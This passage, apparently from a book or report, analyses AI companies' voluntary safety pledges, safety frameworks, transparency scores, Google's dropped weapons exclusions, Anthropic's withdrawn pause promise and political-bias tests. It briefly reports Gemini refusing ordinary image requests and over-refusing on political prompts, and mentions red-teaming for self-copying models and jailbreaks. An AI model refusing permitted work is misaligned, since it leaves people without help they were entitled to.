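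Microsoft's main public evidence is the number of people and reviews. Its responsible AI staff grew from 350 to 400 in the year that it closed the ethics and society team, and more than half worked on the subject full-time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a more critical article from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, assumed the equivalent of 300 full-time responsible AI jobs, about 4% of an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees. The growth is evidence against the simplest criticism, that Microsoft stopped caring about the subject in 2023, but neither figure shows whether anyone listened to these staff.

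Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions to the sensitive uses programme since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. The company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that year, about ten every working day. An automatic questionnaire sorts them by risk, so many presumably need little attention. Like Google's count in 2018, these figures do not show how many reviews changed a product.

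Figures on refusals would help, though they could mislead on their own. Suppose a central team reviews 100 products a year and stops or changes 20. The company then moves the team's members into product teams, and the next year reviewers stop or change only five. Engineers may now be fixing problems before the review, as the company promised, or the reviewers may have stopped objecting. Telling which would require knowing what happened after release. If serious failures among comparable products fell from ten to four, the move probably worked, but if they rose to 20, it probably weakened the reviews.

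It would also help to know how many of the transferred employees were still doing the same work a year later, who decided their pay and promotion, and how often a manager overruled them. Companies have most of this information or could collect it cheaply. An outside auditor could check it without publishing details of unreleased products.

Microsoft's reporting lines are at least public. As of 2026, a Responsible AI Council of vice-presidents oversees the programme, and the company has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Brad Smith leads the council with Kevin Scott, one of the two executives who Montgomery said in 2022 were pressing for speed. Unlike the ethics and society team, Scott is senior enough to delay a launch, but he is also responsible for getting the technology to customers.

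## Pledges made to governments, 2023–2024, and how far they were kept

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months governments were asking AI companies for promises. President Biden convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and that July seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. By the end of 2024, developers had also made pledges at a summit in Seoul and in China. Before these pledges, companies had mostly written their own principles, often after employees or outside researchers had embarrassed them. Officials helped choose the subjects of the new pledges, and they worried more about weapons, hacking and other misuse than about bias. Researchers later found public evidence that companies had done about half of what they promised the White House. By the end of 2025, eight of the 20 companies that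 signed the Seoul commitments had still not published the safety policy they had promised.

### From ethics to safety

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) tracked changes in vocabulary across 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical".

| Mentions on OpenAI's website | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
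|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", "safety" | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| "Risk" | 19 | 9 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| "Trustworthy" | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 32 | 51 | 24 |
| "Ethics" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Mentions of safety rose sixfold in the year after ChatGPT's release. When "ethics" did appear, it was usually in passing. The article that used the word most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included "ethics". Only seven of the 52 research articles OpenAI filed under "Ethics & Safety" mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in OpenAI's research papers, appearing in 31 of 180, and two of the three papers that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

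These are raw counts, so part of the rise may only mean that OpenAI published more text in 2023 and 2024. Counts can also mislead when a word has two meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because engineers use it for the rule by which a trained system picks its next action. OpenAI had never written much about ethics, and the word "ethics" did not appear before 2019, so the table shows mentions of safety growing, not mentions of ethics declining. Google and Microsoft had ethics teams and published principles, so their counts might follow a different pattern.

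Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant ethics washing, but word counts can't establish that, and ethics washing requires a show of ethics, which a company that hardly mentions the subject isn't making. They argue more convincingly that vocabulary affects who gets a say. When the problem is described as safety, the experts are mostly engineers and risk managers, but they might include the people whom a system misjudges if it is described as justice.

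Developers also had good reasons to talk more about safety. A chatbot can help with thousands of tasks, some of them dangerous, while a face classifier's main fault is doing its one task badly for some people. By 2025, several developers had said they could release new models only with safeguards against helping people make biological weapons.

### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight promises in three pages. The companies would

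1. have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other means of telling when AI has generated sound or images;
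6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and suitable uses of each major new model;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy; and
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

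The companies promised governments more specific actions than they had promised in their own principles. An outsider can, in theory, check whether a company rewards people who report flaws, which is easier than judging whether it has avoided "unfair bias".

Bias comes up in three of the eight promises. Red-teaming should cover "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination", which stand last in a list of five concerns, after biological and chemical weapons, hacking, models that control other systems, and models that copy themselves. The public reports should discuss effects on fairness and bias, and research should help avoid both bias and discrimination. Suppose a company finds that its new chatbot writes weaker job references for women than for men. It would keep all three promises by having run the test, mentioning the result in its report and paying for research on the problem. It could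 still release the chatbot unchanged. (In September the White House's summary went slightly further, and had the companies committing to AI that "mitigates" these dangers.)

The July text also limited the promises about particular models to future models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. The promises therefore did not cover the hiring tools and face recognition products that had caused most of the earlier complaints. A company that never caught up with the leaders would have had nothing to test. When the second group signed, the White House changed the limit to models more powerful than the company's own best.

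Both sides presented the pledges as an interim measure until there was regulation. The July text calls them a first step towards binding obligations and states that managing AI's risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as a "bridge to government action". The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. But nobody set a date for those regulations or created a way to check on the companies in the meantime.

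### The Frontier Model Forum and the G7 code

Under the second promise, companies were to establish or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum that month, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is an association of developers, unlike the Partnership on AI. It publishes technical reports on managing the most serious risks of the most capable models.

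The G7 group of rich democracies also issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Its 11 commitments cover areas including risk management, data protection, technical standards and public reporting. Companies had signed the White House text individually but did not do so with the G7 code, which makes it harder to say who has broken it.

### How the companies scored

A year after the first pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that most companies were technically keeping most promises, but often weakly. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not seem to test whether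 their models could copy themselves, although the commitments mention this. Meta replied that it tested for hacking abilities that might be an early sign of self-copying.

Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through internal tests of its GPT-4o model in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Even if this is true, OpenAI may still have kept its promise, because the commitments set no minimum length or standard for the tests.

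The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang of Brown University and three colleagues. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "Insider threat detection program" and "Report limitations". They searched what each of the 16 companies had itself published up to 31 December 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator for which they found enough evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

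| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
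| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average score was 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the study. The scores in the table add up to 252 out of 480 points, or 52.5%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%. The eight that signed in September averaged about 43% by the scores above, or 45% by the study's own figure. The first group's two extra months hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. The researchers suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Officials had negotiated the text with the leading developers, while later signatories such as Palantir and Scale AI mostly did not build large models of their own. Inflection was the only early signatory that scored badly and the only one outside the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's six members took the top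 six places. Membership may help, but company size is at least as likely an explanation, because a large company has more staff to write reports.

The results differed widely between commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helped to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The average score for watermarking was 92%, but this included full marks for eight companies that made no audio or images, so the promise did not apply to them. The other eight averaged 84%.

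The companies had their lowest average score, 17%, on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, meeting two of the three indicators. (The text of one version gives the average as 22.9%, but the company results it describes add up to 8 points out of 48, or 17%.) These low scores look alarming because a thief who copied a powerful model's weights could remove its safeguards.

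### Silence and breach

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the sixth commitment. A company that kept its model weights on isolated machines but told nobody would score zero, while one that published a page about its access controls but enforced them carelessly would get the point. Low scores may therefore understate what companies did, and high scores may overstate it.

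How strongly a company's silence suggests a breach depends on the promise. Security staff have good reasons not to describe their defences, so the 17% score for protecting model weights is weak evidence of a breach. Meta also gives away the weights of many of its models, which leaves it less to protect. But a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws must be publicised to attract reports, so it is hard to see how the eight companies that scored zero on that commitment could have been keeping it.

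The researchers were also lenient where a promise was vague. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation of children. They gave OpenAI both points for rewarding reports of flaws, although Stein-Perlman had faulted it on that promise a few months earlier. OpenAI may have improved its scheme since then, or the standards may have differed between the two checks.

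The study reveals little about bias. The seventh commitment is to prioritise research on avoiding bias and discrimination, but its four indicators concern trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and children. The study covers bias only indirectly, as one of the risks that red-teaming and public reports should address. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. On reporting, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time do not exist. Nobody can therefore say how far the signatories kept their promises on bias.

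The study also does not show whether the pledges changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. OpenAI, for example, had published a system card for GPT-4 four months before it promised to publish such reports. The researchers suggest that six months after a pledge, companies should report what they have done, especially what they would not have done otherwise. They also want governments to write more precise promises and fit them to each company's business.

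Defenders of the commitments told Transformer that voluntary promises came faster than legislation and could serve as a trial for it. But the White House did not ask for results from this trial, so Wang and three colleagues had to reconstruct them from company websites. Rost credits the companies with building more testing and safety procedures than any law required, but rates their pledges as failing on accountability because no outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences.

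### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

While the White House was collecting signatures, a few developers were writing a new kind of document, the safety framework. This is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates the first, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR, a non-profit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, did much to popularise the idea. The British government also promoted it around its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists nine practices, beginning with setting risk thresholds in advance and being ready to pause if the safeguards are not in place.

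A framework is a set of if-then rules. For example, a company might test whether people without training in biology get further in planning a dangerous experiment with its model than with a search engine. It might set the threshold in advance at a rise in their success rate from 10% to 30%. If a new model reaches that threshold, the company can release it only after showing that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with such experiments. These numbers are invented, and real frameworks are seldom so exact. Writing down the threshold early has the same purpose as the fairness targets in Microsoft's internal standard.

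In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. The signatories included companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, as well as leading American ones. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain what it would do if a risk reached that point. In the extreme, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

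That promise is stronger than anything in the White House text, which did not require a company to hold back a product. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The Seoul text also states that signatories "are accountable" for developing AI safely. Under that heading, they promised to assign roles, provide resources and keep reviewing their internal governance. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking them. In Bovens's terms, the companies claimed accountability as a virtue but named no forum that could hold them to account.

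The Seoul text does not mention bias, discrimination or fairness. One long sentence repeats the White House promises almost word for word, but it omits the phrase about harmful bias and discrimination from the promise to research societal risks, and the effects on fairness from the promise of public reports. Three of the eight White House promises, made ten months earlier, had mentioned bias. Its omission is firmer evidence of a change in priorities than OpenAI's word counts, because governments and more than a dozen companies agreed on these texts.

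Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, made safety commitments of their own in December 2024, which closely resemble those from Seoul.

### The February 2025 deadline

Checking whether a company has published a document is easier than checking whether it protects its model weights. About a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 frameworks.

| | First 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
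|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower or more general | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the first 16 signatories had kept their promise, though xAI's framework was only a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, and seven of the other 13 wrote one afterwards. Defenders of voluntary pledges can fairly cite those seven as support, since no law then required a framework, and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft might not have written one without a deadline.

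The companies that missed the deadline did not publish frameworks later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names the same 12 companies in December 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had not published a framework. Mistral in France and Inflection in the United States had not published one either. The eight companies that missed the deadline faced no formal consequences because the commitments did not provide for any.

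Whether the other 12 kept the promise depends on what a framework has to contain. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, checked each part of the pledge and found that most of the first 16 signatories had fallen short on at least one. It named Mistral, as well as Meta and xAI, which METR counts as having published frameworks.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's the highest at 34% and Cohere's the lowest at 8%. They acknowledge that this is a severe standard for such a young field. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most could have done much better without inventing anything.

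Many of the frameworks leave the most important decisions to the company's discretion. For instance, they say the company "may consider" a pause without making clear who has the final decision. Several also measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. This creates the same problem as in the two-firm game, because once one company releases a risky model, the others may treat the same risk as acceptable.

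These grades cover what companies wrote, not what they did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. Companies can also easily change their frameworks. By July 2026, four of the leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to reviewers quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

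### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In both the White House and Seoul pledges, developers promised to publish information. The longest-running measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in October 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products.) The index scores each developer out of 100, with one point for each item it discloses, such as the sources of its training data, the energy it used or the results of its risk tests.

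| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | They collected what was already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports and could add new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled six; many indicators were new or stricter |

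Part of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, so the table does not simply show openness rising and then collapsing. Once companies could fill in a report, they each disclosed new information on about 16 items on average. Some of it was useful detail about the computing power behind their models, and some was simpler, such as a statement that a company did not employ people to create training data.

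Part of the fall in 2025 also came from a change in method, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old indicators with a harder set. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all did badly. DeepSeek got 32 points, Alibaba got 26, and xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs, though among the top three companies, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google's long delay in documenting Gemini 2.5 led British lawmakers to ask about its public commitments. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that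 74% of the companies researchers approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among the previous participants that declined to prepare one in 2025.

Of the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but fell to the last two places in 2025. OpenAI had scored highest on the White House commitments, based on evidence from the end of 2024. These results are compatible because the index covers many things that the commitments leave out, such as training data and energy use. The gap was even wider for IBM, which scored 95 on the index in 2025, the highest score ever, but only 53% on the White House commitments. IBM also never published a safety framework for severe risks.

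IBM's customers may explain its high score. The index's top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what is in a product before they build on it and can choose another supplier. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers do not expect market pressure to make companies more open about training data, computing power or the effects of models after release, and think that governments may have to require it.

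## Promises withdrawn and bias redefined, 2025–2026

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it had ruled out since 2018, including weapons, from its AI principles. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Both companies could make these changes without anyone else's consent. Meanwhile, the US government and several developers began using "bias" to mean political slant. A company could therefore keep promising to avoid bias while testing for political slant instead of what the word had meant before.

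### Google's exclusions

Google had introduced its exclusions with the words "we will not design or deploy AI in the following application areas". Google's *AI Principles*, which replaced that text, has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress) and excludes no application areas.

| Subject | Principles of 2018 | Principles of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
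| Weapons | None whose principal purpose is to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
| Human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight and "due diligence" to align with those principles |
| Risk of harm | Where the risk is material, proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh it | Develop AI whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
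| Bias | Avoid unfair bias, particularly by race, gender, income, political belief and other listed characteristics | "Avoid unfair bias" |
| Accountability | Opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal | Feedback mechanisms |

Both versions of Google's AI principles weigh benefits against risks, but the 2018 version separately banned weapons, whatever their benefits. Under the new version, Google could approve a weapon if it judged the benefits large enough and the project consistent with international law.

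Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the change, gave three reasons. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that governments and international bodies had published common standards since 2018. It also argued that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI, and that companies should help them build AI that "supports national security". Someone who thinks democracies need good weapons can fairly object to a ban on building them, but none of these reasons explains why Google dropped the surveillance clause, which had covered only surveillance that broke accepted norms.

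The post did not mention that Google had removed the exclusions. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Markey's office called the new language vague in a letter to Google. A Google worker quoted in Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025) said staff widely felt that the company should stay out of the "business of war", a phrase from the 2018 protest letter. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of the Ethical AI team, predicted that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people" (also quoted in Common Dreams' *'Corporate War Machine'*).

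In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google's agreement states that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon, and that Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

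About 1,000 employees signed a letter against the deal, compared with more than 3,000 against Project Maven in 2018, and this time Google did not back down. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a researcher describes spending several months asking senior people in AI to help preserve the laboratory's commitment against autonomous weapons, but nearly all of them declined.

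The 2018 exclusions might not have blocked the Pentagon deal, because injuring people is not Gemini's principal purpose. But until February 2025, employees could have asked managers to explain how the contract complied with a published rule.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

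| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments |
| May 2025 | Use equivalent interim measures; if they fail, withdraw the model; pause training of equally or more capable ones | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, if it admitted the overall risk and pressed for US regulation |
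| February 2026 | For the most capable models, delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match | Anthropic may go ahead, and explains why in a public report |

Anthropic's exception to the pause, which applied if competitors were careless, therefore predated 2026. It first appeared in the policy's second version, in October 2024, and was still in a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, conclude that the pause had always been conditional in principle, but that Anthropic let people believe it was binding.

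Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was about competition. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. Some safeguards it might eventually need, such as protection of model weights from the most capable state hackers, were probably impossible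 for one company to build alone.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause.

Anthropic replaced the promise with published safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It kept its existing safeguards. An outside review is compulsory only if a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, though a company needs no policy to do so.

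The promises to delay under certain conditions resemble a deal that would benefit both firms in the two-firm game, in which each tests if the other does. Such a deal works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful because competition discourages companies from pausing. Anthropic had known about the competition when it made the promise. By its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it withdrew the promise, so it had not yet had to keep it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

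Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to think that admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. They had never thought a pause likely. They still see a loss, because a pause would have required a sacrifice that made it a believable warning, while a report in which the company rates the risk as high but defends the release anyway will attract much less attention. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

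Anthropic's argument strongly supports binding rules but gives little reason to rely on the company's own. If no developer can maintain caution alone, voluntary safety frameworks will fail when they matter most. Anthropic's board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that advises on the policy, and didn't need agreement from anyone outside the company.

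### The Gemini images and the federal order

In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also drew popes and America's founders as women or people of colour, and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Within days, Google stopped it from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people, which suits a request for someone walking a dog, but had not allowed for requests where showing a range was plainly wrong. The tool had also become far more cautious than Google intended.

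Image generators trained on web pictures often depict doctors or executives as white men, and Google had been trying to correct this. Data Driven Daily, a technology website, cites the episode as a case of overcorrection. Many American conservatives thought it showed that the companies' work on bias was itself biased.

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cited the Gemini images as an example without naming Google. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful and put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements or "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's definition of DEI includes the concepts of unconscious bias and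 systemic racism, and the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". It also includes discrimination by race or sex, so the order keeps part of the older concern.

The order nevertheless reverses how many developers had understood the problem. In the image search where 10% of the chief executives shown are women, raising the share to 50% could be a remedy under Google's 2018 principle against "reinforcing" bias but a violation under the order. The neutrality principle applies to what developers do intentionally, whereas most of the failures that outsiders exposed in the 2010s came from careless choices of data.

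In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. If a vendor breaches the terms and does not fix the breach, the agency can end the contract. Model cards began as a way to publish error rates by race and gender, and federal buyers now use them to check for ideological neutrality. Because the guidance prescribes no particular test of neutrality, much of the evidence still comes from the developer.

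### The companies' tests of political slant

Some developers had already started using "bias" to mean political slant. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had well-known "issues with bias" and had historically leaned left. OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic published its own in November.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
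| Prompts | About 500, covering 100 topics, each worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics; each pair requests the same task from opposing political viewpoints |
| What it scores | Five faults: giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason | Whether both requests get equally helpful answers; also whether answers acknowledge opposing views, and how often the model refuses |
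| Grader | An OpenAI model, GPT-5 | An Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks using another Claude model and GPT-5 |
| Main result | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones | Even-handedness: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
| Who designed the measure | OpenAI | Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions |

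These measures can disagree, much as the fairness measures did over COMPAS, though neither company's approach is unreasonable. Suppose a chatbot writes a furious liberal essay for a liberal user and an equally furious conservative one for a conservative. Anthropic's main measure, which compares how the model treats the two sides, could rate the pair as perfectly even-handed. OpenAI's assesses whether each answer is calm and balanced, so it would penalise both for amplifying the user's slant.

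Outsiders can rerun Anthropic's test, and two competitors' models scored higher on it than the company's own. But a Claude model graded Claude's answers, and both tests concentrate on American politics.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users showed any sign of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how many answers concern politics. If one in 100 did, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

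Llama 4's results depended heavily on which company designed the test. Meta reported that the model refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics and showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused 9% of the time and came last for even-handedness, 30 points behind Grok. The two companies used different prompts, so both reports may be accurate.

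The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested for slant using a measure that no developer had designed. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), they had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans. A correct answer can please one party more than the other, so perceived slant does not prove inaccuracy. But the result makes it hard to dismiss the complaint that models lean left as a partisan invention.

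### What happened to race and gender

The companies were meanwhile cutting programmes to diversify their own staff. Meta closed its diversity programmes in January 2025. Google dropped its diversity hiring targets the week it revised its AI principles, and told staff that as a federal contractor it had to consider recent court decisions and executive orders. These programmes covered employment, not product testing, but the two are connected. Former employees blamed the gorilla label partly on how few people had tried Google Photos before its release. Practitioners surveyed by Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, widely agreed that diverse teams help make AI more ethical and trustworthy, though the survey recorded opinions and did not compare products.

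Federal policy moved the same way. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI fairness" from the goals it set for researchers working with its AI Safety Institute and added reducing "ideological bias". In July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended deleting references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk-management guide, which lists fairness among the properties of a trustworthy system.

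OpenAI and Anthropic still reported tests for race and gender bias in 2025. Their system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 include results on BBQ, a set of questions that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes about race, gender, age, disability and several other characteristics. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asks who was uncomfortable with the technology. If the text doesn't include the answer, the model should say that it cannot tell.

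But both cards give overall scores, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed for model cards. As Gender Shades showed, a good average can hide poor results for one group. BBQ tests for bias through reading-comprehension questions, so a chatbot that passes it might still write weaker job references for women.

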